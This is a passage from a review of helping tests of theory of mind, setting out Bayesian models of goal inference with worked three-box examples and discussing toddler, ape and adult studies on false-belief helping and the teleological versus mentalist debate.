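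To calculate the likelihood, the observer assumes that actors are roughly rational. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in 2009, each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the agent tends to take short paths. It sometimes takes a worse step, but less often when a parameter called β is higher. Without this allowance for error, one odd step would rule out a goal.

The 2009 model had no separate term for belief. It assumed the agent could see the whole maze, so the agent's beliefs always matched the facts. The model is therefore a formal version of the *teleological stance*, a proposal by György Gergely and colleagues that infants relate an action directly to a goal and a situation, without representing beliefs. A helper that reasoned this way would treat a mistaken actor as if she knew the truth.

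*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to the model and called the result Bayesian theory of mind. The model works out what an agent can see from where it stands, updates the agent's beliefs to match, and calculates what someone with those beliefs would do. In the main example, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The scene contains no Mexican truck, so they could only have identified his favourite by considering what he had wrongly expected to find.

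Observers of the student have to infer his belief and desire together, but the helper in a helping test already knows what the actor has seen.

For the choice of help, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, define a helper as an agent that is rewarded when another agent is. Its reward is the other agent's expected reward, multiplied by a number that represents how much it cares, minus the cost of its own action. A negative multiplier turns the helper into a hinderer. Leaving out the helper's own costs, the value of a given kind of help is:

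Value(help) = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal | action, belief) × V(help, goal)

V(help, goal) is how much that help would benefit an actor with that goal. The helper chooses the help with the highest value.

Ullman and colleagues assumed that every agent knows the true layout of the maze. When the actor is mistaken, the helper has to use her beliefs to infer her goal and the facts to decide how to achieve it. A helper that used her beliefs for both would correctly infer that she wanted the toy, but then open the empty box where she thinks it is.

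### A worked example with three boxes

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and someone has moved a toy from A to B. The actor then tries to open A. She may want the toy, or she may have another purpose, such as putting something in the box.

An actor who wants the toy tries the box where she believes it is with probability 0.9, and each of the other boxes with probability 0.05. An actor with some other purpose tries each box with probability 1/3. Before the actor does anything, the helper thinks the two goals are equally likely, so the goal prior for the toy is 0.5.

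Suppose she did not see the move and believes the toy is still in A. The product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the toy goal and 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 for the other purpose, so the posterior for the toy goal is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.167) = 0.73. If she did see the move, she would rarely try A if she wanted the toy. The product for the toy goal then falls to 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and its posterior falls to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.167) = 0.13.

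Suppose also that each kind of help is worth 1 to an actor with the matching goal and nothing to an actor with the other goal. The value of fetching the toy is then the probability that she wants it. Although she does the same thing in both cases, fetching the toy is the better choice when she is mistaken (0.73 against 0.27), and opening A is better when she knows the truth (0.87 against 0.13).

An ignorant actor has no reason to prefer any box, so she tries box A with probability 1/3 whatever she wants. Her attempt therefore gives no evidence about her goal, and the helper keeps its prior.

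| What the actor believes | Chance that she tries A if she wants the toy | Posterior for the toy goal | Helper fetches the toy if its prior is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy is in A (false) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Nothing about where it is | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The toy is in B (true) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

### When a helper that attributes beliefs still fails

A helper that attributes beliefs can still fail the test, as the last column of the table shows. The help changes between the false-belief and true-belief conditions only if the helper's prior for the toy goal is between about 0.27 and 0.87. A helper with a prior of 0.2 opens A even for the mistaken actor, because its posterior for the toy goal rises only to 0.40. A helper with a prior of 0.9 fetches the toy even for an actor who knows where it is, because its posterior falls only to 0.57. Both helpers represent the actor's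 beliefs correctly, but their choices alone don't distinguish them from helpers that follow a fixed rule.

A strong expectation that people want objects might explain why the 16-month-olds and the apes chose roughly at random when the actor knew that the box was empty. In the example, a helper with a prior of 0.87 would be undecided only in that condition. This is speculation, because nobody measured their priors. An experimenter could estimate the prior by having the actor come back and stop before touching any box, then recording what the helper does for her.

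The helper may also be unsure what the actor believes. Suppose it gives probability *q* to her thinking that the toy is in A, and the rest to her thinking that it is in B. If she wanted the toy, she would then try A with probability 0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). With equal priors, the helper should fetch the toy whenever *q* is above one third. In the false-belief condition, the helper therefore needs only a moderate suspicion that she is mistaken. But the same threshold can cause errors in the true-belief condition, where a helper that thinks there is a 40 per cent chance she missed the move will fetch the toy when it should open A. So it matters that the helper can plainly see the actor watching.

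Opening A would show someone who wants the toy that the box is empty, and she could then look elsewhere. The example assumes that this is worth nothing to her. If it is worth more than about 63 per cent of what she would gain from being handed the toy, the helper should open A in the false-belief condition too. An experimenter would count this as a failure, although the helper had identified both her goal and her mistake. The problem goes away if the helper can act only once and the actor cannot search again afterwards.

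Real helpers also don't always choose the best option. Modellers usually allow for this with a *softmax* rule, in which the probability of choosing a kind of help is proportional to exp(value/τ). Better options are more likely but not certain, and a larger τ makes choices more random. With equal priors and τ = 0.2, the helper in the example fetches the toy 91 per cent of the time for the mistaken actor and 2 per cent of the time for the informed one. With τ = 0.5, the figures are 71 and 19 per cent.

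That second pair is close to the 72 and 16 per cent that Buttelmann and colleagues found at 18 months, but the match is very weak evidence for the model, because a modeller could fit many different pairs of percentages by adjusting the prior and τ. The model makes a risky prediction only if the modeller sets both the prior and τ from other data, such as practice trials, before the test begins.

### Five helpers compared

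The same reasoning applies to helpers that do not attribute beliefs. The table compares five helpers when the actor tries A and the toy is in B. The entries hold if each helper follows its rule without error and the helper that attributes beliefs has a prior between 0.27 and 0.87.

| Helper | Actor has a false belief | Actor has a true belief | Actor is ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists with whatever the actor tries | Opens A | Opens A | Opens A |
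| Always fetches the toy | Fetches the toy | Fetches the toy | Fetches the toy |
| Reads the goal from context | Fetches the toy | Opens A | Fetches the toy if the scene suggests that she came for it |
| Tracks only ignorance | Fetches the toy | Opens A | Fetches the toy |
| Attributes beliefs | Fetches the toy | Opens A | Fetches the toy if its prior is above 0.5 |

Comparing the false-belief and true-belief conditions rules out the two fixed rules, but the other three helpers make identical choices in both.

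The helper that reads the goal from context corresponds to the teleological account. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, tested 54 children aged 18 to 32 months to compare this account with the mentalist one. The teleological account can predict a difference even though a helper that ignores beliefs would assign the same likelihood to the same pull at the same box, because the prior probabilities of the goals can differ. In their 2009 model, Baker and colleagues make the prior depend on the environment, so some goals can be more likely than others before anyone acts.

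Suppose that a woman who puts a toy away, leaves and comes back seems 90 per cent likely to want it, while one who stays and watches someone move it seems only 50 per cent likely to. The helper assumes in both scenes that she knows the toy is in B, so it uses a likelihood of 0.05 for the toy goal. Its posterior probability that she wants the toy is 0.57 in the first scene and 0.13 in the second. It therefore fetches the toy in the first scene and opens A in the second, as if it had considered her beliefs.

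To rule out this explanation, the two conditions must suggest the same goals equally strongly before the actor touches a box. That is hard to arrange when she is absent in one condition and present in the other. If she leaves and returns in both, and only the timing of the move changes, the prior over her goals is less likely to differ.

A helper that tracks only ignorance fetches the toy for an ignorant actor, but so does a helper that attributes beliefs, if its prior that the actor wants the toy is above 0.5. With a prior of 0.7, for instance, the helper that attributes beliefs puts the probability that the actor wants the toy at 0.86 for the mistaken actor and 0.70 for the ignorant one, so it fetches the toy for both. Adding an ignorant actor separates the two helpers cleanly only when the prior is between 0.27 and 0.5.

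The condition is more useful when the helper's choices vary randomly. With equal priors and τ = 0.5, a helper that attributes beliefs fetches the toy 71 per cent of the time for the mistaken actor and 50 per cent of the time for the ignorant one, whereas a helper that tracks only ignorance fetches it equally often for both. The Leipzig apes showed a similar difference, though the two actors had also behaved differently towards the object. Detecting such a difference takes many trials, and failing to find one would not show that the helper ignores beliefs.

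### Swapping two objects that the actor might want

A stronger design uses two objects, X in box A and Y in box B, and the actor might want either. While she is out, someone swaps them, so A now holds Y and B holds X. She comes back and heads for A.

She walks towards A believing that X is in it, so she probably wants X, and the helper should bring it from B. If she had watched the swap, she would know that A now holds Y, and the same walk would mean that she probably wanted Y. With the same numbers as before and equal priors for the two objects, the probability that she wants X is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.95 if she missed the swap and 0.05 if she saw it.

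Both boxes contain something, so both goals are plausible, and the result depends much less on the prior. A helper that attributes beliefs will change its help between conditions if its prior for X is between about 0.05 and 0.95. The helper might infer from the actor's absence that she has come back for something, but it cannot infer which object she wants.

| Helper | Actor missed the swap | Actor saw the swap |
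|---|---|---|
| Assists with whatever the actor tries | Opens A, which holds Y | Opens A, which holds Y |
| Always fetches its favourite object | Brings its favourite | Brings its favourite |
| Reads the goal from context | Brings Y | Brings Y |
| Tracks only ignorance | Brings X or Y at random | Brings Y |
| Attributes beliefs | Brings X | Brings Y |

The helper that reads the goal from context brings Y because Y gives the actor an objective reason to go to A. The helper that tracks only ignorance knows that she may be wrong about where things are, but it doesn't know what she thinks is in A, so it can't tell from her walk towards A which object she wants.

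With only two objects, a helper could still choose correctly by assuming that anyone who missed something will go to the wrong place, and so bringing whatever is in the other box. Adding a third object, Z, which stays in box C throughout, can reveal whether a helper is using this rule. If the actor heads for A, the rule doesn't determine whether to bring X or Z. If she heads for C, she wants Z and is right about where it is, even though she missed the swap. A helper that attributes beliefs would bring her Z, while one that follows the rule would bring something else.

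A helper that only remembered what the actor last saw in each box would still pass. It would need to track what she saw, not just whether she missed something, but some researchers would hesitate to call that attributing a belief.

In the Sefo task, a spoken version of this design, a child has to ignore the adult's pointing to succeed. An actor who only walks towards a box and finds her way blocked does not tell the child which box to open, but the child might still treat her walk as a kind of pointing. Practice trials should therefore include helping someone get an object from a box other than the one she is approaching.

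### How people infer goals, and how they help

These predictions are useful only if real helpers reason roughly this way. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched and judged, and it supports the inference step better than the choice of help.

In the first maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 adults watched an alien move among three possible goals and rated how likely each one was. In the best model, the alien could change its goal on the way, and the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. Predictions from a crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, correlated almost as well, at 0.96.

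The two differed in scenes where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was informative. In one scene, the alien went round a wall that had a gap in it. Going through the gap would have been a quicker way to reach one of the goals, so people thought that goal less likely. The crude rule did not capture this because it used only the last step. A high overall correlation can therefore hide the fact that most scenes do not distinguish the explanations. A false-belief condition used alone has the same problem.

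The food-truck study, with 16 participants and 73 scenarios, compared a full model with a version that assumed the student's beliefs were always true. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. For the other version, the correlations were 0.72 for wants and close to zero for beliefs. Ignoring what someone believes therefore makes it harder to work out what they want, which is the assumption behind helping tests.

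Baker and colleagues also tested a rule based only on movement, with ten weights fitted to people's answers. It predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, at 0.77, but did worse on wants, at 0.62. Judgements about beliefs alone would have given little reason to prefer the full model.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* reverses the problem by telling people the goal and asking about the beliefs. Forty-one people watched a player look for keys in boxes to reach a treasure chest, then ranked three statements about what the player believed. The probability of each statement predicted the rankings poorly (a correlation of 0.36). A measure of whether the belief would have affected the player's actions predicted them much better (0.81). People would rather say that the player thinks there is a key in box 1 than that the player thinks box 2 is empty, even when both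 statements are true. In a helping test, the actor's belief about the toy similarly explains why she pulls at the box, so it ought to be the belief that comes to mind. However, helpers aren't asked to describe beliefs, as the people in this study were.

Ullman and colleagues tested whether people recognise help as their formula implies. Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one in a maze and judged whether the large one was helping, hindering or pursuing an object of its own. The formula's predictions for helping correlated with the adults' judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.67 for a model based on visual cues such as distance and movement. The cue-based model detected that the large agent had a social goal but often could not distinguish helping from hindering.

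The formula missed some of what people count as help. In one scene the small agent was already close to its goal when the large one pushed it a step closer. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help others towards goals that are unlikely to be achieved, which the formula does not explain.

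All of these people were spectators, but Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, studied people who were helping. Eighty pairs each played ten online games with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player, the principal, had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other player could move a block or pass.

Kumar and Steyvers's basic model of the helper has the same two steps as the worked example. It uses the principal's moves to calculate a probability for each goal, then values each possible move by how likely it is to bring the true goal closer. Real helpers were more cautious than the model. They passed on more than 40 per cent of first turns and about a quarter of all turns, helping more as the game went on. A second model, which is more likely to pass when the two leading goals are close in probability, matched their behaviour more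 closely. This only weakly supports the rule for passing, because Kumar and Steyvers added it to account for passing and fitted it only to first moves. They also suggest that some helpers may not have known which goals were possible.

A helper who does nothing at first may therefore be waiting for more evidence. It has less reason to wait when there are two possible goals and one informative action, as in the three-box example. A test with many possible goals should let the helper watch several actions before counting doing nothing as a failure.

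When several opening moves would have brought the principals equally close to their goal, they tended to choose ones that ruled out more alternatives, which made the goal easier for their helpers to infer. In one layout, moving an exposed blue block was consistent with six goals, while moving a green block off a blue one was consistent with twelve. The principals did this without being told to communicate. A human actor in a helping test might do the same without meaning to, and a helper might expect it. An artificial actor can follow a fixed policy that doesn't depend on who is watching. The game doesn't show how helpers deal with false beliefs, because both players could see all the blocks.

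Children may struggle more with choosing the best help than with recognising help. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) tested whether children take helping to mean making someone's goal easier or more rewarding to reach. They began with 12-month-olds, who watched one character clear a path for another. The infants did not look reliably longer when the helper opened a longer path instead of a shorter one, or when it moved an obstacle that was not in the way. They did look longer when the helped character took a needless detour, so they had understood its goal.

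Sixty-four three-year-olds then did two tasks. In one, two rocks blocked two gaps in a wall, and the children chose which rock to move so that a character could get an apple. With one apple, 59 per cent chose the rock that opened the shorter path. With an apple behind each gap, 45 per cent chose the rock in front of the nearer apple. Neither result differed reliably from chance. In the other task, the children watched two characters move rocks and said which one had helped. They picked the character who had shortened the path 61 per cent of the time when the other had done something irrelevant, and 64 per cent of the time when the other had got in the way. Both results were above chance, the first only just.

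Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest that the children thought of help as any action that leaves someone better off than doing nothing would. Moving either rock let the character reach an apple, so either choice counted. The effects were small, and the children always had the same two tasks in the same order, so the difference between choosing and recognising help needs confirming. But if the suggestion is right, a child who knows that the actor wants the toy might still open the empty box for her and regard that as help, because she can now see that the toy isn't there. An experiment can distinguish this child from one who misread the actor's goal only if the wrong choice is of no use to the actor.

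## Controls that separate belief attribution from simpler explanations

In the two-box test, a helper that attributes beliefs makes the same choices as one that infers the goal from context or one that tracks only whether the other person is ignorant. Telling them apart requires another condition in which these helpers would act differently. Researchers have tried several such conditions with toddlers, but both sides have overstated how decisive the results are.

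### The trick, the owner and the toy

When Priewasser and colleagues set out to repeat the two-box experiment, they noticed that its two conditions differed in more than the actor's belief. The assistant plays a trick on the actor only in the false-belief condition, which makes the scene look like hide-and-seek. Moving the toy behind the actor's back also suggests that it belongs to her, since the assistant would not need to be secretive if anyone were allowed to move it. And an actor who stops playing to fetch her keys presumably wants to continue when she returns, whereas one who stands by while somebody else moves the toy may have lost interest in it.

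Any of these differences could lead a child to expect the actor to want the toy before he touches a box. In *How to help*, Allen (2015) found a sign of this in the original data. The seven 2½-year-olds who told the actor where the caterpillar was did so before he had tried to open anything. On the mentalist account, they should not yet have known what he wanted, because they were supposed to infer it from his pull at the box.

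Allen then ran an experiment with 70 children aged three to five. One group did the original false-belief condition. A second group did what he called the *clairvoyance condition*, which began in the same way, with the assistant secretly moving the toy from box A to box B. The actor then came back and pulled at B, which she believed was empty. Allen reasoned that a child who considered her belief would conclude that she wanted an empty box and open A for her, whereas a child who expected her to want the toy would open B.

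The children opened the toy's box 84 per cent of the time in the false-belief condition and 82 per cent in the clairvoyance condition, with no difference between ages. Allen concluded that they were not using the actor's false belief to decide how to help.

Priewasser and colleagues share his doubts about the original study but did not find this persuasive. Someone who pulls at a box she thinks is empty may have a reason for opening that particular box, rather than wanting just any empty one. A child should therefore open B whether the child thinks she wants that box opened or thinks she wants the toy. The five-year-olds' choices support this objection. They opened B as often as the three-year-olds did, and hardly anyone doubts that five-year-olds can attribute false beliefs, so opening B cannot be a sign that a child lacks this ability.

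Buttelmann made a related point in his reply. In the original test, the toy is in one box and the actor pulls at the other, so the child has to weigh the two cues against each other. In the clairvoyance condition, both cues point to the same box, and a child would have to resist both to open the empty one. He added that the actor's behaviour makes no sense given what she believes. Puzzled children may have settled for the box that both cues pointed to.

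Allen's third condition gave the actor a reason to want an empty box. The actor told the children that Oscar the Grouch was outside putting toys in his dustbin, filled one box with toys to hide them, and left to hide others. The assistant moved the toys to the other box, without trickery. The actor came back with her arms full and pulled at the box she thought was empty. Of the three-year-olds, 88 per cent opened the box with the toys, compared with 43 per cent of the four-year-olds and 25 per cent of the five-year-olds, though there were only seven or eight children of each age.

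The older children evidently took account of why she needed a box. But a child could help correctly without considering her belief, by noticing that she had toys to put away and that only one box had room. The condition therefore shows that context can change how children help, but it provides little evidence about whether they also use beliefs. Buttelmann doubts that it provides any evidence about toddlers, since even the four-year-olds found the task hard.

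He also pointed out that 18-month-olds had passed two helping tests that involved no trick: the unexpected-contents task and Knudsen and Liszkowski's task, in which infants warned an adult. Infants therefore do not need a trick to pass this kind of test, though he accepts that the trick could have improved their performance in the two-box test. He proposed running the two-box test on infants of the original ages, with and without the trick. Because nothing else would differ between the two versions, this would be a better control than either of Allen's conditions.

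### Reasons without beliefs

Even if the child can tell from context what the actor wants, the child still needs a way to understand what the actor does next, which the teleological account is meant to provide. *Pro-social cognition* (Roessler and Perner, 2015) explains the account with the example of Max, who takes an umbrella. A mentalist would say that Max wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep him dry. A teleologist would say that getting wet is unpleasant and that an umbrella prevents it. The teleologist's explanation mentions only facts about the world, including what is good or bad for Max.

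Such facts can also give other people reasons to act. If it would be bad for Max to get wet, anyone with a spare umbrella has a reason to lend him one. Roessler and Perner think this is why toddlers help so readily. A child who understands an action in this way already sees why it would be good for the action to succeed. On the mentalist account, understanding what someone is trying to do is separate from wanting to help them.

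They acknowledge a gap in the account. A fact can be Max's reason for acting only if he is aware of it, and awareness sounds like a mental state. They suggest that young children need only a simple grasp of attention. A child who shows someone an interesting book expects them to look at it, and can understand this in terms of how interesting the book is and where the person is looking. This works only when people respond to how things really are, so it does not cover an actor who pulls at an empty box to get a toy.

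Priewasser and colleagues therefore propose that in the false-belief condition, the child infers the actor's goal from what happened before she left. The child sees her enjoying the toy and having to leave it, and so expects her to come back for it. When she goes to a box that does not contain it, the child corrects her. In the true-belief condition, the child has less reason to expect her to want the toy, and so helps with the box she is trying. If this explanation is right, it should not matter which wrong box the actor tries when she has not seen the toy moved.

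### A third box

Before testing this, Priewasser and colleagues checked that they could reproduce the original result. Buttelmann visited their laboratory, supplied a video of his procedure and commented on recordings of their own procedure. On his advice, they loosened the locks so the boxes would make a noise when the actor pulled at them, and stuffed the caterpillar with plastic foil so it would make a noise too.

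In this first study, with a final sample of 28 children, 13 of the 14 in the false-belief condition directed the actor to the toy. In the true-belief condition, only 6 of 14 (43 per cent) went to the box she had tried, compared with 81 per cent in the original experiments. Priewasser and colleagues had no good explanation for the lower rate, except that most of the children did not seem to know what the adults wanted from them.

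Two of the 13 had opened the empty box first. They gleefully showed the actor that it was empty, then opened the other one to reveal the caterpillar. The original rule scores the first box a child touches, so these two had failed. Priewasser and colleagues recoded them as successes, as Allen had done with six similar children. This seems right, since the children plainly knew where the toy was and that the actor did not. But the difference between the two conditions depends heavily on the recoding: on a two-tailed test, p was .077 with it and .42 without it.

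The second study had a final sample of 90 children aged 18 to 32 months. Thirty-seven were tested in the original conditions with an extra box present, and 53 were tested in two new conditions (the paper's abstract gives 54, the figure quoted earlier). The toy began in box A and the assistant moved it to box B, so it was never in box C. In the new conditions, the actor came back and tried box C.

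| Condition | Box the actor tries | Mentalist prediction | Teleological prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old false belief | A | Child goes to B | Child goes to B |
| Old true belief | A | Child goes to A | Child goes to A |
| New false belief | C | Child goes to C | Child goes to B |
| New true belief | C | Child goes to C | Child goes to C |

The theories make different predictions only in the new false-belief condition. There, the actor thinks her toy is in A, so she has no reason to look for it in C. According to Priewasser and colleagues, a child who worked out the actor's goal from her belief should conclude that she wanted C open for some other reason. A child who already expected her to want the toy should take her to B.

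Eighteen children went to B and six to C. Two of the 18 had opened C first to show that it was empty, so the count without recoding is 16 to 8. That split could easily arise by chance, but it is far from the strong preference for C that the mentalist account predicts. Children were more likely to choose C over B in the new true-belief condition than in the new false-belief condition (p = .031).

The third box also made the data noisier. Children chose the centre box, which was nearest the actor, 53 per cent of the time, whichever box was there. This did not favour either theory, because the experimenters had varied the boxes' positions. In the two old conditions, the children leaned towards the toy's box whether or not the actor had seen the move, but neither preference was reliable. When Priewasser and colleagues excluded every child who had chosen the centre box, the results in the old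 conditions looked much more like those of their first study. This is reassuring, but the exclusion removed about half the sample for a reason that became apparent only after they had seen the data.

They also admit that teleology does not itself predict that children will open an empty box for an actor who knows the truth. They took that prediction from the original results. The new false-belief condition is therefore the only one in which their theory makes a prediction that the mentalist theory, as they describe it, does not.

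### Seeing a mistake without attributing a belief

The philosopher Pierre Jacob disputed the explanation and the test in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, a 2017 post on the website Cognition and Culture. Priewasser, Rafetseder and Perner answered him in the comments, and he replied.

Jacob first questioned whether the trick could explain anything without belief, on the grounds that a child who sees that the assistant is tricking the actor has to understand that the assistant means to give the actor a false belief. The three psychologists replied that young children love hide-and-seek without understanding this, and often seem unaware that a hider should keep the seeker ignorant. Jacob answered that the assistant's behaviour counts as sneaky only because the actor had put the toy somewhere else first. That seems wrong, because people sneak presents into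 cupboards when the recipient has no belief about them, and a toddler can notice giggling and glances at the door without knowing what they are for.

His next objection was that a child can't recognise the actor's choice of box as an error, let alone correct it, without representing her false belief. The reply was that the choice is an error simply because the toy isn't in the box, whatever the actor believes. This reply works, because an observer can recognise an error by knowing only the actor's goal and a fact that prevents the action from achieving it. For example, anyone can see that a wasp beating against a closed window is going the wrong way to get out, without attributing a belief about windows to it.

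The child must already know the actor's goal, though, and Jacob doubted that a teleologist, who thinks only in terms of objective reasons, could know it. The actor has no objective reason to open an empty box, so her action ought to baffle such a child. The psychologists replied that the child has worked out the actor's goal before she acts. Given that goal, there are good reasons to go to B, and the child sees that she has gone elsewhere by mistake. Jacob thought that children could form this expectation about her goal only after seeing the assistant move the toy, whereas the psychologists thought that they formed it before the actor left. An experimenter could test this by leaving the toy where it was until the actor returns in some sessions.

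The last disagreement was over the third box, C. Jacob denied that a mentalist has to predict that children will go to it. He argued that a mentalist can accept that the trick, the actor's ownership of the toy and her interest in it all suggest that she wants it. The child may be baffled when she pulls at C but still know that she wants her toy and is wrong about where it is, in which case the most useful thing to do is bring it to her. The psychologists called this cherry-picking. They said that if the child can tell from the earlier events what the actor wants, the original experiment no longer demonstrates belief attribution, because the child could have helped correctly without attributing a belief.

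Both arguments succeed, because they are about different claims. Jacob is right that children who attribute beliefs might go to B, so the third box does not show that toddlers lack the ability. But as his opponents point out, his defence gives up the inference from the actor's belief to her goal, and the two-box test was evidence for the ability only because of that inference.

### The third box in the Bayesian model

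For the three-box example, the table gives the probability that the actor wants the toy, as calculated by two helpers, one that considers her belief and one that assumes she knows the toy is in B.

| What the actor has seen and done | Considers her belief, prior 0.5 | Considers her belief, prior 0.9 | Assumes she knows, prior 0.5 | Assumes she knows, prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, tries A | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
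| Missed the move, tries C | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Saw the move, tries C | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

When the mistaken actor tries C, a helper that considers her belief fetches the toy if its prior that she wants the toy is above about 0.87. This threshold would fall to 0.69 if the helper thought that someone who wanted the toy would try each wrong box with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05. A toddler who has just watched the assistant play a trick with the actor's favourite toy could well have a prior that high. The 18 children who went to B therefore count against the inference that someone who tries a box her belief does not explain must want something else, but not against belief attribution itself.

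For any given prior, the two helpers reach the same answer when the mistaken actor tries C, because neither thinks the toy is likely to have brought her there. When she tries A, a helper that considers her belief should be surer that she wants the toy and should fetch it more often than when she tries C, whereas a helper that ignores her belief should fetch it equally often in both cases. So the most informative comparison in the study is between the old and new false-belief conditions.

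The data show no sign that children fetched the toy more often when the actor's belief explained her choice of box. They preferred B three to one in the new condition and had no reliable preference for it in the old one. But fewer than 40 children took part in the two old conditions combined, and with a prior close to 1, both kinds of helper would nearly always fetch the toy anyway. A larger study could be more informative if it made this comparison with a toy the actor is only moderately likely to want.

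The model also gives the same answer for an actor who missed the move and one who saw it, if both try C, but the children treated the two differently. Either the context gave them different priors, as the teleological account holds, or they thought the toy would be more useful to someone who did not know where it was. The second possibility alone is enough to explain the difference. A helper with a prior of 0.9 in both conditions would fetch the toy for the mistaken actor and open C for the informed one, provided it valued bringing the toy to the informed actor less than about three-quarters as much as bringing it to the mistaken one. Such a helper would work out the actor's goal from the context, then consider what she knows when choosing how to help.

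### Ignorance

That helper would only have to notice that the actor did not know where the toy was, without representing a false belief. Children who track ignorance could therefore also have produced the third-box result.

The control for this is a condition in which the actor is ignorant, and its results were unclear for both the Leipzig apes and the children who caught the hungry bear.

Barone and colleagues considered whether children performed at chance with the mistaken bear because half of them attributed beliefs and got it right, while the other half did not and got it wrong. If so, children who passed a standard false-belief task should also have caught the mistaken bear more often. The researchers could check this because each child had done both tasks, and they found no such relationship after controlling for age.

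They also suggest a cleaner ignorance condition. The actor should miss the hiding, with no second move, and the adults should say as little as possible. The child should also be free not to choose.

### Mistaken identity

Helpers might attribute to the actor something more than ignorance but less than belief, and this is harder to rule out. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose that people have two systems for tracking what others think. The early, efficient system records relations between a person, an object and a place. It can register that the actor last encountered the toy in box A, which is enough to pass any test about where something is, but it cannot represent *how* she thinks of the toy. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman is with her and Clark Kent is somewhere else, though they are the same man. A record of who is where cannot capture her mistake. On this theory,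 toddlers should fail a helping test in which the actor is wrong about what an object is.

*Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?* (Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues, 2017) tested this with soft toys that turn inside out to become something else, such as a bunny that becomes a carrot. In the first experiment, toddlers averaging 31 months old learned about the toy's two forms while a puppet called Susi was away. Susi then received the bunny, put it in a box and left. An experimenter turned it into a carrot and put it back in the box, either while Susi was away or after she returned and could watch. The experimenter then took the carrot out in front of Susi and laid it a metre from the box. Susi tried to open the box.

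If the adult had missed the change, she would think that her bunny was still inside the box, and a child could help by handing her the carrot. If she had seen it, she must want the box open for some other reason. Other children took a version in which the experimenter moved an ordinary toy between two boxes. The second experiment, with children averaging 26 months, used two toys in this location version to make the memory demands of the two versions more similar.

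| Experiment | Children analysed in each version | Location: did help differ between conditions? | Identity: did help differ between conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | Yes (p = .037) | No (p = .166) |
| Second | 48 | Yes (p = .018) | No (p = .207) |

These p values come from one-tailed tests. The pattern fits the two-systems theory, but finding a reliable difference in only one version does not show that the versions differ. When Fizke and colleagues compared the two false-belief conditions directly, they found a difference in the first experiment (p = .037) and none in the second (p = .379). They say the findings are not particularly strong. They also point out that the ideal help in the identity version is more complicated, because the child should show Susi that the carrot is her bunny.

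The location results are useful on their own because children's help depended on whether the actor had seen the move, even though she left and came back in both the true-belief and false-belief conditions. Children therefore could not have inferred what she wanted from her absence alone. However, the experimenter acted sneakily only in the false-belief condition, so the trick remains a possible explanation.

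Jacob also criticised the identity test in *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet’s belief*, another post on Cognition and Culture. He argued that Susi may not know that the carrot is the bunny, which is different from believing that it is not. Alternatively, children may assume that she does know, because a toy's reversibility, unlike its location, is a lasting feature that she could have learned about earlier.

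The first point matters less than he suggests. Susi put a bunny in the box and never saw a bunny come out, so she has a false belief about what is in the box, whatever she thinks about carrots. The second is more plausible, although the experimenter told the children that Susi didn't know. A two-year-old might not take this in, or might forget it once Susi was holding the toy. But four-year-olds understood a spoken version with the same kind of toy, and Fizke and colleagues cite *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind* (Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy, 2018) as finding the same pattern of help with objects that had no hidden side. So the toys themselves probably don't explain the result.

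Other studies suggest the opposite. Buttelmann, Suhrke and Buttelmann (2015), in *What you get is what you believe*, reported that 18-month-olds showed an understanding of belief when an object was not what it seemed. *14-Month-olds anticipate others’ actions based on their belief about an object's identity* reports a similar ability at a younger age. Fizke and colleagues object that the 2015 study and others like it each used a single kind of scene, which leaves room for simpler explanations. They also object that nobody had first checked that older children or adults understood the scenes as intended. The evidence does not settle whether toddlers can track more than where people last saw things until one laboratory's identity test is replicated in another.

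### Helping with whatever the actor is doing

Adults can attribute beliefs, so testing them is a good way to check whether a helping test detects that ability. In *Mindreading in the balance*, Zani, Butterfill and Low (2020) gave 42 adults a live version of the two-box test. A woman who posed as another participant put her ring in one of two boxes, and the experimenter moved it to the other, either while she faced a corner wearing headphones or while she watched. The experimenter told her aloud to retrieve the ring, and she then tried the empty box and asked for help.

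When a woman tried to open a box, adults opened that box for her 83 per cent of the time if she was mistaken about where the object was, and 87 per cent of the time if she knew. Under the usual scoring, this means they ignored her belief. But a balance board showed that before she chose a box, they leaned very slightly towards the empty one if she had not seen the object being moved, and towards the full one if she had. Among those who opened the empty box for the mistaken woman, 7 of 15 referred to mental states when explaining why they had not opened the other.

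Zani and colleagues suggest that adults may think it best to do what the other person seems to expect, even when they know she is mistaken. They also acknowledge that the woman may have given unconscious cues that affected how people leaned. Either way, a helper that opens the empty box may still understand the actor's mistake. This is another reason to make the wrong kind of help useless to the actor, and to tell helpers whether to help with what she is doing or what she is trying to achieve.

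### Controls for a new test

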